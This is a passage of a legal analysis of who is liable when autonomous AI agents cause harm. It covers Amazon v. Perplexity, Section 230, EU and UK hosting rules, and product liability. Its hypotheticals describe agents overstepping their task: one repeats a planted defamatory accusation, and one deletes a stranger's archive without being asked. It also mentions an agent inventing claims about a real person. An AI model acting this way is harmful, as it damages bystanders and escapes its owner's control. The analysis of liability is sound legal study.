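Citing *Power Ventures*, Amazon argued that it had withdrawn permission and that its customers' consent could not replace its own. It also argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions were really Perplexity's, because Perplexity's servers directed them, and it quoted Perplexity's claim that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity replied that its computers never connected to Amazon's, because Amazon's pages went to the customer's computer and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and argued that the software had no intent apart from the user's. Amazon therefore used the agent's autonomy as an argument for holding its developer liable, while Perplexity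 played that autonomy down.

District Judge Maxine Chesney, who had called the case close, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. A court can make this kind of temporary order before trial if the claimant is likely to win. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a broad order that required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, stop creating or using Amazon accounts for them, and destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

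On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so the court had to decide who was using it to access Amazon's servers. On the evidence so far, that was the customer. Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not alone count as access. *Power Ventures* did not settle the question, because the court in that case assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and analysed only whether it had permission.

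Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's servers, its customers might have committed a crime by helping, and he doubted that Congress wanted that. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risk examples from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site.

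The court decided only that, on the evidence then available, Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had gained access within the meaning of two statutes. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes negligence and defamation, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access. Some coverage made the ruling sound broader. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, wrote that no statute lets retailers bar the agent traffic they now face. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but thought Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

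Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, warning of "rogue actions and unintended consequences" if website owners could not set the terms on which agents enter (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon had until about 9 December to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless it obtained an extension.

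Meanwhile, the lawsuit went back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could be important if it concerns how the Assistant connects to Amazon, because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never communicating directly with Amazon's. No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity is liable to Amazon for anything.

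### Breaking a site's rules

A footnote in the August opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who uses an agent where the terms forbid it may therefore be in breach of contract, even without breaking anti-hacking law. Breach of contract is not a crime, and the host can sue without showing $5,000 in losses. But it generally has to prove how much money the breach cost it, and Amazon would struggle to show that it lost money because an agent made a purchase for a customer. For an ordinary customer, the more realistic penalty is losing the account.

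A host's terms bind the customer, who accepted them when opening the account, but they may not bind the harness developer. The host could instead accuse the developer of wrongfully inducing customers to break their contracts. It would have to show that the developer knew about those contracts and either meant to disrupt them or knew that disruption was nearly certain. A letter like Amazon's would be good evidence of the developer's knowledge.

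Amazon has also used its terms against Meta's agent, Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already announced that Muse could not see people's passwords. Customers who sent Muse to shop got a popup saying that continued access by an unauthorized agent broke conditions they had agreed to. The popup refers only to contract terms, but it could also help Amazon prove that a customer knew agents were forbidden.

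In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that if hosts rely more on contracts, people could face serious legal risk for failing to check whether they are allowed to use an ordinary website. But he accepts that Amazon made its wishes clear, and that hosts need legal backing against hostile traffic. Some proposals would give customers a right to delegate access to an agent, which would limit what a host's terms could forbid.

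### Whom a host can sue

If the customer is the one who accesses the site, a host that wants to use the hacking statutes may have to sue its own customers. The Ninth Circuit thought Congress was unlikely to have exposed Comet's users to criminal liability on the facts before it. The court didn't consider a customer who receives a personal ban and then sends the agent back under a new account. That customer would be in much the same position as Power after Facebook's letter, and the host would have a strong claim.

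A claim against an agent's maker depends on whose computer connects to the host. The OpenClaw Foundation runs no part of an owner's copy, so an access claim against it would be even weaker than Amazon's against Perplexity. The model provider's role is close to that of Perplexity's servers. A company that runs both the agent and its browser on its own servers is more exposed, because its computers connect to the host's and a court could more easily treat it like Power.

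Whether the developer keeps helping its users may also affect who is liable. Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing seats and helped disguise their requests by relaying them through its own internet addresses. He wonders whether the August ruling would put the blame on the brokers instead of RMG, or whether Amazon should win under other legal theories. He predicts that courts will look closely at what developers do for their users, and that this will lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

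A host that invites agents gives up most of these claims. Moltbook published instructions for agents to register and post, so it can hardly argue that agents following them lacked permission. It would still have a claim against anyone who used a stolen key or returned after a suspension. It could also forbid particular conduct in its terms, but breaking such a rule with a valid key would normally be a breach of contract rather than access without permission, as *Van Buren* suggests.

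### The login in Harm B

The stranger in Harm B, whose archive the agent deleted, never agreed to let an agent into the shared folder. But the storage service had given the owner's account permission to open the folder and delete its contents. Under *Van Buren*, that permission means the login was not hacking, even though the agent botched the clean-up. The sergeant in that case also had permission to use the database he searched, and taking a bribe to search it did not make his access hacking.

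The result might change if the stranger had made the scans read-only and the agent had bypassed that setting, because the agent would then have exceeded what the account allowed. The stranger would still have to show that the owner intended the bypass, which is difficult when the agent acted unprompted. The waitlist in the Australian fitness-class case is harder to classify because the gym's software had no barrier. American courts would have to decide whether a missing check counts as permission, and *Van Buren* does not fully settle that.

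The stranger might have a stronger claim if the storage service had already banned the agent. The agent's access could then be unauthorized, and the federal Act lets anyone who suffers a loss from a violation sue, not only the computer's owner. So the claim could depend on whether the service had sent the agent's owner a warning that the stranger knew nothing about. *Power Ventures* suggests that a ban in the service's general terms would not be enough.

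The Act also requires a loss of at least $5,000. The cost of restoring data counts, but the stranger paid only $3,000. Losses to several people can be added together, so another $2,000 spent by the storage service on investigating the deletion would be enough. A separate provision on sending a command that damages data can apply even to somebody with a valid login, but it requires an intention to cause damage, and this owner only wanted more space.

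California's statute suits the stranger better, though negligence remains the simpler claim. The statute sets no minimum loss, lets the owner of the data sue, and allows a court to award lawyers' fees. One of its offences covers knowingly accessing a computer system and deleting data without permission. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Christensen* that someone with a valid password can still be liable under this statute for misusing data. The agent's owner would reply that the right to edit the folder included permission to delete, and that they didn't know the archive would be deleted.

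### Losses outside the hacking laws

These rulings barely help the tradesman in Harm A. The agent used its own valid account on a forum that welcomed agents, so nobody broke in. Even if somebody had, the federal Act mainly covers the cost of responding to an intrusion, repairing systems and data, and revenue lost when a service is interrupted. It probably wouldn't cover the $40,000 of work that customers cancelled because of what they read.

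An agent's users may also have complaints that a host's claim would not resolve. In November 2026, Perplexity faced a class action over privacy in its Comet browser. The case centres on whether a setting for access to browsing history works, according to *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026).

If the agent's owner raised the autonomy defence, the tradesman could still quote the Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool. The OpenClaw Foundation and the model provider could quote the same passage to argue that the owner alone was responsible for the post. Neither argument would be decisive, because the court limited its reasoning to access and left tort claims open.

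## Intermediary law and the platform host

The tradesman in Harm A has good reasons to sue the forum. He knows its name, it may belong to a company as rich as Meta, and it showed the accusation to the customers who cancelled. His chances depend heavily on where he sues, because American law usually protects a host even after a victim complains, while European law stops protecting a host that knows a post is illegal and leaves it up.

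### The three elements of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". To be protected, a defendant has to show that it provides or uses such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that somebody else provided the information.

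The forum easily meets the first element, because the definition covers almost any service that gives multiple users access to a server. The second depends on what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability, whatever the victim calls the claim. Defamation meets it most clearly, because publication is part of the wrong. Under the reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a negligence claim also fails if the duty would require the host to monitor other people's posts.

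A host that ignores a complaint is also acting as a publisher. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), somebody posted Kenneth Zeran's phone number in fake adverts for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received many abusive calls and argued that AOL had been too slow to remove the adverts. He lost because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the court counted decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content as a publisher's traditional functions. If the forum meets all three elements in Harm A, it is not liable to the tradesman for the post, even for leaving it up after his letter.

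A promise to remove content can change this. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a Yahoo employee told a woman that the company would take down fake profiles of her posted by her former boyfriend, but it did not. The Ninth Circuit let her sue over the broken promise. A forum employee who assures the tradesman that the post will be removed could therefore expose the forum to liability it would not face if the employee had said nothing.

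### Whether an agent's post comes from somebody else

The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The agent is neither a person nor an entity, and its owner lent the account but wrote nothing. The tradesman might argue that this leaves only the forum as the provider.

This argument is clever but weak. The forum only has to point to another person or entity partly responsible for the post, and there are three candidates: whoever planted the accusation, the company whose model composed the post, and the owner who set the agent running. Section 230 doesn't require the victim to be able to find that provider or win a case against them. So the owner's lack of fault makes a defamation claim against the owner harder, but it doesn't weaken the forum's protection.

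The tradesman has a much better argument if the host is one of the contributors. If Meta owns the forum and the agent runs on a Meta model, the same company composed the words and published them. Lawfare raises a similar question about Grok, the chatbot that replies in public threads on X when users ask whether a post is true. When a host's own AI writes a reply under its own account, it is hard to identify anyone else who provided the whole reply.

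Courts have started to separate AI that writes content from AI that sorts or removes it. In *Bouck*, a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of adverts. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the same court later dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the claims. A host without Section 230 protection can therefore still defeat a claim. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the site kept its protection even though it used generative AI to moderate posts.

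### Prompting and ranking posts

A host can also lose protection by shaping what its users write. *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) concerned a site that made people looking for shared housing state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop these answers, because it required them and they were what allegedly broke the housing laws. It still protected the site for what users typed into an open comment box. Under the resulting test, a host loses its shield if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Providing a neutral tool that somebody misuses is not enough. (Roommates.com eventually won, because the court later decided that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate.)

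In its original skill, Moltbook told agents to come back regularly and follow the forum's latest instructions. An instruction to read and reply resembles the open comment box, even if it makes agents post more. An instruction to name dishonest local traders would be closer to the compulsory questions. The forum could change those instructions at any time, so the tradesman would need the version the agent fetched that night.

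The tradesman could also argue that an agent is less free than a person to ignore a prompt. The court in *Roommates.com* relied on users' "voluntary inputs", whereas OpenClaw's scheduled prompt tells the model to follow its checklist strictly. A judge might accept that the forum's instructions influence agents more than a suggestion influences people, but the tradesman would still have to connect those instructions to the false accusation.

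Platforms are usually protected from liability for ranking a post highly, at least in the western states. In the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two Rohingya women alleged that Facebook's algorithm had promoted hateful posts and so fuelled violence against their people in Myanmar. The court held in April that matching users with content is publishing. It also found that Facebook had not materially contributed to the posts, because it had not told users what to write and its algorithm had not singled out anti-Rohingya posts. If votes on the forum had pushed the accusation to the top of the page, the forum could rely on this ruling.

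The three judges followed precedent reluctantly. Judges Berzon and Fletcher would not protect recommendations at all, and they endorsed *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which another federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. That case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her videos of a self-asphyxiation "challenge". The result in Harm A may therefore depend on where in the country the tradesman sues. The Rohingya plaintiffs asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

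Judge Nelson's separate opinion could matter even more to the tradesman. The Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* explains that he would restore the traditional distinction between publishers and distributors. A distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable for a defamatory work if it knew or should have known about the defamation. If the courts adopted his approach and Section 230 protected only publishers, the tradesman's letter could end the forum's protection.

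### Claims about design

Some victims avoid Section 230 by suing over how a site works. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Snap could have fixed the filter without checking users' messages.

The tradesman could similarly argue that a forum for agents should require a human to approve any post about a named person, but this argument would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit. His loss comes from the post's content, and *Doe 1 v. Meta* distinguishes *Lemmon* on this ground.

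A complaint about reporting tools is more promising. *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X* (Berg, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed negligence and defective-reporting claims against X over sexual videos of two boys. On a forum where humans are supposed only to read, an outsider may have no button for reporting a lie. The tradesman could try to recover for work he lost while looking for someone to contact, but not for what he lost on the first night.

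State courts have also allowed claims about platform design to proceed. In April 2026 the Nevada Supreme Court held that the state's claims about addictive features concerned the design of Meta's platforms, not the posts on them, as Meta's *Application for Extension of Time to File Cert Pet* (2026) recounts. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed a similar case to proceed that month, according to WLF's *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026). These cases concern features that affect millions of users regardless of what they read, so they offer only a little guidance on liability for a single false post.

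In *California v. Meta*, decided on 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A host that fails to get a claim dismissed therefore generally can't appeal until the case is over. The ruling changed how the law works in practice, though Congress had not changed its central sentence. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, argues that early dismissal was the whole point of the law. The digital rights group EFF objects that the panel overlooked a passage in *Roommates.com* about sparing websites "costly and protracted legal battles".

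Their concern is reasonable for a small forum that can't afford years of litigation. But a trial judge can still dismiss a weak claim at the start and permit an early appeal on a difficult question. The ruling mainly helps the tradesman by improving his bargaining position if his claim survives the first motion.

The Supreme Court has so far declined to hear these disputes, turning away two Section 230 cases in October 2025 (Reason, 2025) and another in May 2026 (Mealey's, *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA*, 2026). These refusals don't endorse the lower courts' rulings. In August 2026, Meta asked the Court to review the Nevada decision (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

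### The owner, the harness developer and the model provider

Section 230 also protects users, which could help the agent's owner. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that this protection covered a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article. If the agent had copied the planted accusation word for word, its owner would have much the same defence.

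Instead, the agent restated the accusation as fact from its own account. The tradesman would argue that this was a new statement, which customers found more believable. The owner would reply that the defamatory part, about taking deposits and disappearing, was already in the planted post. If the agent added no facts of its own, the owner may well have the better argument. The tradesman could then lose against both the forum and the owner, however careless they were, and nobody can find the person who planted the lie.

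The harness developer would start with the definition of an interactive computer service, which includes an "access software provider". The statute defines this as a provider of software or tools that filter content, "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, or transmit, search, organize or translate it. OpenClaw does several of these things. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that a maker of security software met this definition, partly because customers' copies connected to the company's update servers. The OpenClaw Foundation doesn't run its users' copies, so it would have to rely more on the access its software gives to other people's servers.

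The foundation could also show that it wrote neither the planted post nor the agent's version. The main dispute would be whether the claim treats the foundation as a publisher. The tradesman would argue that his claim concerns a default setting that let commands run without approval. The foundation would reply that the setting harmed him only through a defamatory post, so his claim concerns publication.

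The third element is the problem for a model provider, because its model composed the sentence. Section 230's list of access software's functions does not include writing something new. At the Supreme Court's oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates text goes beyond picking or digesting content and so falls outside the protection. The Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

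The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output. AI companies may argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. The article argues that this defense should fail when the false claim did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also rearrange words they have seen before, yet are still liable for defamation.

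Harm A is an unusually good case for the provider because the false claim already existed. The provider could compare its model's work to digesting or translating a post that the harness had sent it. It could not make that comparison for the details that Scott Shambaugh says the Rathbun agent invented about him.

### Liability for helping someone else's wrong

A defendant without immunity is not automatically liable. The tradesman may accuse the host or software makers of helping the person who planted the lie, but two Supreme Court rulings make that claim difficult to win.

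In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their sites, recommended its posts and did too little to remove them. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and the companies had given the group the same service as everyone else. Farella Braun + Martel's *Big Tech Breathes Sigh of Relief After Justices' Terror Rulings* quotes a lawyer who described the result as "business as usual" for recommendation algorithms.

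*Cox v. Sony* (2026) concerned copyright, to which Section 230 does not apply. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices that its subscribers were copying music illegally and cut off 32 subscribers over two years. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on contributory infringement, which is liability for someone else's infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this liability requires intent, which a claimant can show only if the defendant induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

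OpenClaw is not tailored to defamation, since people mostly use it for ordinary tasks. Under this reasoning, its developer or a model provider would not be liable merely for knowing that some agents would spread lies. A skill called "ruin a competitor" would be different because it would be tailored to defamation. Neither ruling directly governs defamation, because one applied an anti-terrorism statute and the other copyright law. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor's concurrence in *Cox* would have kept other forms of secondary liability available.

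The rulings also don't protect a company from liability for its own carelessness. The tradesman would have a stronger case arguing that the developer chose an unsafe default than that it took part in a stranger's scheme.

### The European Union's conditional exemption

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request as long as it doesn't know that the content is illegal. For a damages claim, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove or block the content to keep the exemption. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. The exemption only limits liability, so the tradesman would still need a claim under national law, such as German or French defamation law.

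The forum is therefore normally safe from a damages claim when the agent posts. It can lose that protection if the tradesman sends a complaint that gives the exact address of the post and explains why it is illegal. Under Article 16, such a notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A forum can't tell from a bare denial whether a tradesman kept somebody's deposit, so he should attach proof, such as receipts for the finished jobs.

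German courts expect a host to pass a specific complaint to the author and to remove the post if the author doesn't answer. This works less well when the author is an AI agent, because the reply may come from the same software that posted the false claim. A sensible host would require a reply from the agent's owner.

Suppose customers cancelled $30,000 of work before the notice and $10,000 after it. A forum that ignored the notice could owe at most the later $10,000. It might owe less if some of those customers had read the post before the forum could reasonably have removed it.

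A host that stops being neutral can lose the exemption even if no one has complained. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace plays an active role when it helps sellers improve or promote their offers. In its 2021 ruling on YouTube, the Court accepted that automated recommendations alone don't show that a host knows about particular illegal content. A host is therefore fairly safe when it ranks content in the ordinary way, but is more likely to lose the exemption if it writes instructions for agents.

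Article 6 also excludes content from a user who acts under the host's "authority or control". This would cover agents that the forum runs itself. The tradesman could argue that it also covers an outside agent that fetches the forum's instructions every few hours and follows them. The forum would answer that the owner could remove the line from the checklist at any time. The tradesman's argument would be strongest if the forum had used its file to tell agents to repeat warnings they read on the forum.

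Data protection law gives the person harmed another route to a claim against the platform. In 2018, an unknown person posted an advert on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the advert about an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it, according to Mondaq's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*. Removal within an hour would probably have been quick enough under the hosting exemption.

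The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) nevertheless ruled that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advert. A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) explains that the hosting exemption does not excuse a breach of those duties, and that some of them apply before publication. If an advert contained sensitive data, the marketplace had to check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it generally had to refuse the advert unless that person had explicitly consented. Taylor Wessing (2025) applies the same reasoning to the exemption in the Digital Services Act, which replaced the older rules at issue in the case.

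The ruling may not apply to every forum. According to Orrick's *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025), an important reason for finding that Russmedia was a controller was that its terms let it reuse customers' content for its own purposes. Social media companies often have similar terms. LexBlog urges caution because the case involved sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy.

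The accusation in Harm A is personal data because it identifies a real person. But an allegation about unpaid deposits is not sensitive in the way information about sex or health is, so the duty to check before publication may not apply. The tradesman could still argue that the forum, as a controller, broke its general duty to keep data accurate. If he succeeded, he might recover losses he suffered before he complained, which the hosting exemption would otherwise prevent.

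### Bots under British law

Under section 55 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, a bot can count as a user if it interacts with user-generated content and the service's provider doesn't control the bot. Content that a person posts through an automated tool also counts as that person's. A forum with enough of a connection to the UK is therefore not exempt from the Act just because its members are software.

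Under the Act, hosts have to judge whether a post is criminal, and many criminal offences depend on a state of mind. When a bot made the post, section 192 requires hosts to consider the mental state of whoever they may assume controls the bot, or of the actual controller if they know who that is.

However, the Act is of little use to the tradesman. The regulator, Ofcom, can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the tradesman can't use the Act's safety duties to claim damages. Those duties mostly concern criminal content and the protection of children, and defamation is no longer a crime in England. The Act also makes it an offence to send a false message, but the sender must know that it is false, and the owner was asleep at the time.

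The tradesman's claim against the forum would come under defamation law. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defence if it did not post the statement itself. This normally protects the forum until he complains. After that, the forum can lose the defence if he can't identify the poster well enough to sue and the forum mishandles his complaint. Under the regulations, the forum has 48 hours to contact the poster. If the poster doesn't answer by the end of the fifth day, the forum has another 48 hours to remove the post. In Harm A the tradesman has found the owner, so the forum would probably keep this defence and he would have to sue the owner instead.

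### The host's own security failures

Rules about user posts don't cover a host's failure to protect its own systems. AIMultiple points out that Moltbook's open database was an ordinary misconfiguration that no agent caused. An owner whose keys leaked could sue over poor security without treating the forum as a publisher. The owner would still have to prove a loss and overcome any limit on liability in the terms.

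The tradesman's position is less clear if an intruder used a stolen key to publish the accusation. The forum would be answerable for the break-in, but would argue that the intruder's words caused his loss. In *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024), criminals hijacked YouTube channels to promote a cryptocurrency scam. A California appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of the victims' claims, but let them try again with claims about the verification badges YouTube had put on some of the channels. A forum's label saying that an agent has a verified human owner is the forum's own statement, even if an intruder is posting through the agent.

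Section 230 would probably be irrelevant in Harm B, because the stranger's complaint is that the storage service destroyed an archive, not that it published someone else's words. The service's simpler defence is that it carried out a deletion command from an account with permission to delete. That defence would fail if its software had ignored a read-only setting or lost a backup it had promised to keep.

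## Product liability for the makers of the model and the harness

If the forum is immune and the agent's owner has only $5,000, a victim will want to sue whoever made the software. Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injury it causes, even to people who never bought it. A pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the carmaker, and the tradesman in Harm A and the stranger in Harm B are in a similar position. But courts developed these rules for physical goods that hurt people or damaged their belongings. The tradesman lost income and the stranger lost files, which makes their claims harder than the pedestrian's.

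### Design defects and warnings in the United States

American product liability is mainly state law, and it covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. Copies of a program are normally identical, so someone harmed by an agent would usually sue over its design or warnings.

States use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many states the victim must describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm. California lets victims use either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim there shows that the design caused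 the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The risk-utility test suits the stranger better, because few people have settled expectations about what an agent will do when its owner asks for more space. As an alternative design, the stranger could propose the same program with OpenClaw's existing approval prompts switched on for deletions. The OpenClaw Foundation would answer that people use agents to avoid approving every step, which is a fair point about opening a web page but a weak one about permanently deleting files from a shared folder.

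A design claim against the model provider is harder. The stranger would need an expert to show that the provider could have trained the model to ask before deleting other people's files without making it much worse at everything else. The expert would also have to show that this training would have saved the archive. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, two agents running on the same model gave opposite answers to the same request, so one successful test of a safer model would prove little.

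A maker must also give reasonable warnings about risks it can foresee. OpenClaw's security documentation tells operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, which is blunter than most warnings. The stranger could argue that few home users read that page, but would usually have to show that a more prominent warning would have changed what the owner did. Some states make this easier to prove by presuming that users follow adequate warnings. A good warning doesn't excuse a design that the maker could have made safer at reasonable cost, especially when the person at risk is a bystander who never sees the warning.

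Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American judges applying existing law probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they think the technology benefits society. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The difference between strict liability and negligence may be smaller than it sounds, because courts applying the risk-utility test weigh much the same factors as in a negligence claim. But a product claim is about the design rather than how hard the company tried, so a long record of safety work is a less complete defense.

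Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts can sometimes assign liability without examining how a system works internally. Her example is a driverless car that runs a red light, which itself suggests that something was wrong. Her argument applies less clearly to Harm B, because the agent had a valid login and an instruction that it could satisfy by deleting files. The argument would be much stronger if the agent had deleted the archive after its owner asked for a weather forecast.

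### Whether software counts as a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, defines a product as tangible personal property. Other things count as products when people distribute and use them in a way similar enough to tangible personal property. If an agent isn't a product, its victims have to prove negligence.

Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do its job. An agent can resemble either the book or the charts,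 since the post about the tradesman is closer to the book and the command that deleted the archive is closer to the charts.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is worse for anyone suing the makers of a free harness. New Jersey's courts used a charitable foundation's risk assessment tool to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A man they released allegedly killed June Rodgers's son, and she sued the foundation. A federal appeals court held that the tool wasn't a product under New Jersey law, because the foundation didn't distribute it commercially and because it consisted of information and guidance. The OpenClaw Foundation could rely on the first reason. The second applies less well to OpenClaw, which carries out actions itself and doesn't just give advice.

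The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. Until Congress passes this bill or a similar one, whether a product liability claim against an AI developer can succeed depends on the state and the judge.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on an AI system as a product involves a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. Among other things, she alleged that the app didn't properly check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

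In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The claim against Google could continue partly because Garcia alleged that Google made a component, the underlying language model, and took a substantial part in building it into the app.

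In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar cases in other states, but they did not publish the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. At the pleading stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that a claim like this can reach the exchange of evidence.

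The tradesman would therefore have to complain about the software's design, for example that the harness lets an agent publish accusations without anyone's approval. A complaint that the agent called him a thief would concern expression. A judge might still decide that the design complaint is also about expression, because the design hurt him only through the accusation.

### Four obstacles for a claim over an agent

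The model provider has a defence that Character Technologies lacked, because American law generally protects the maker of a sound component that somebody else builds into a dangerous product. A screw manufacturer, for example, doesn't have to study every machine that uses its screws. A component maker is still liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially helped integrate it and the integration made the product defective.

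A provider that sells access to anyone with an API key can argue that, like the screw manufacturer, it only supplies a component. Garcia's claim against Google depended on the allegation that Google was closely involved in building the app, and most providers have no such involvement with OpenClaw. OpenAI is more exposed than the others because it employs OpenClaw's founder and has paid for his use of language models. A victim would still have to show that OpenAI helped integrate the model that caused the harm. The component defence also fails if the model itself is defective, for example because it is unusually easy to manipulate.

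A claim against the manufacturer can also fail because the operator changed the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for a design that somebody else had substantially altered. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn about alterations it can foresee.

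Every OpenClaw agent changes after installation. Owners add skills and adjust permissions, and the standard personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. A developer that encourages changes will have difficulty arguing that they were unforeseeable. In Harms A and B the owner kept the default settings, so a defence based on unforeseeable changes hardly applies. It would be much stronger for the Rathbun agent, whose personality file had been rewritten.

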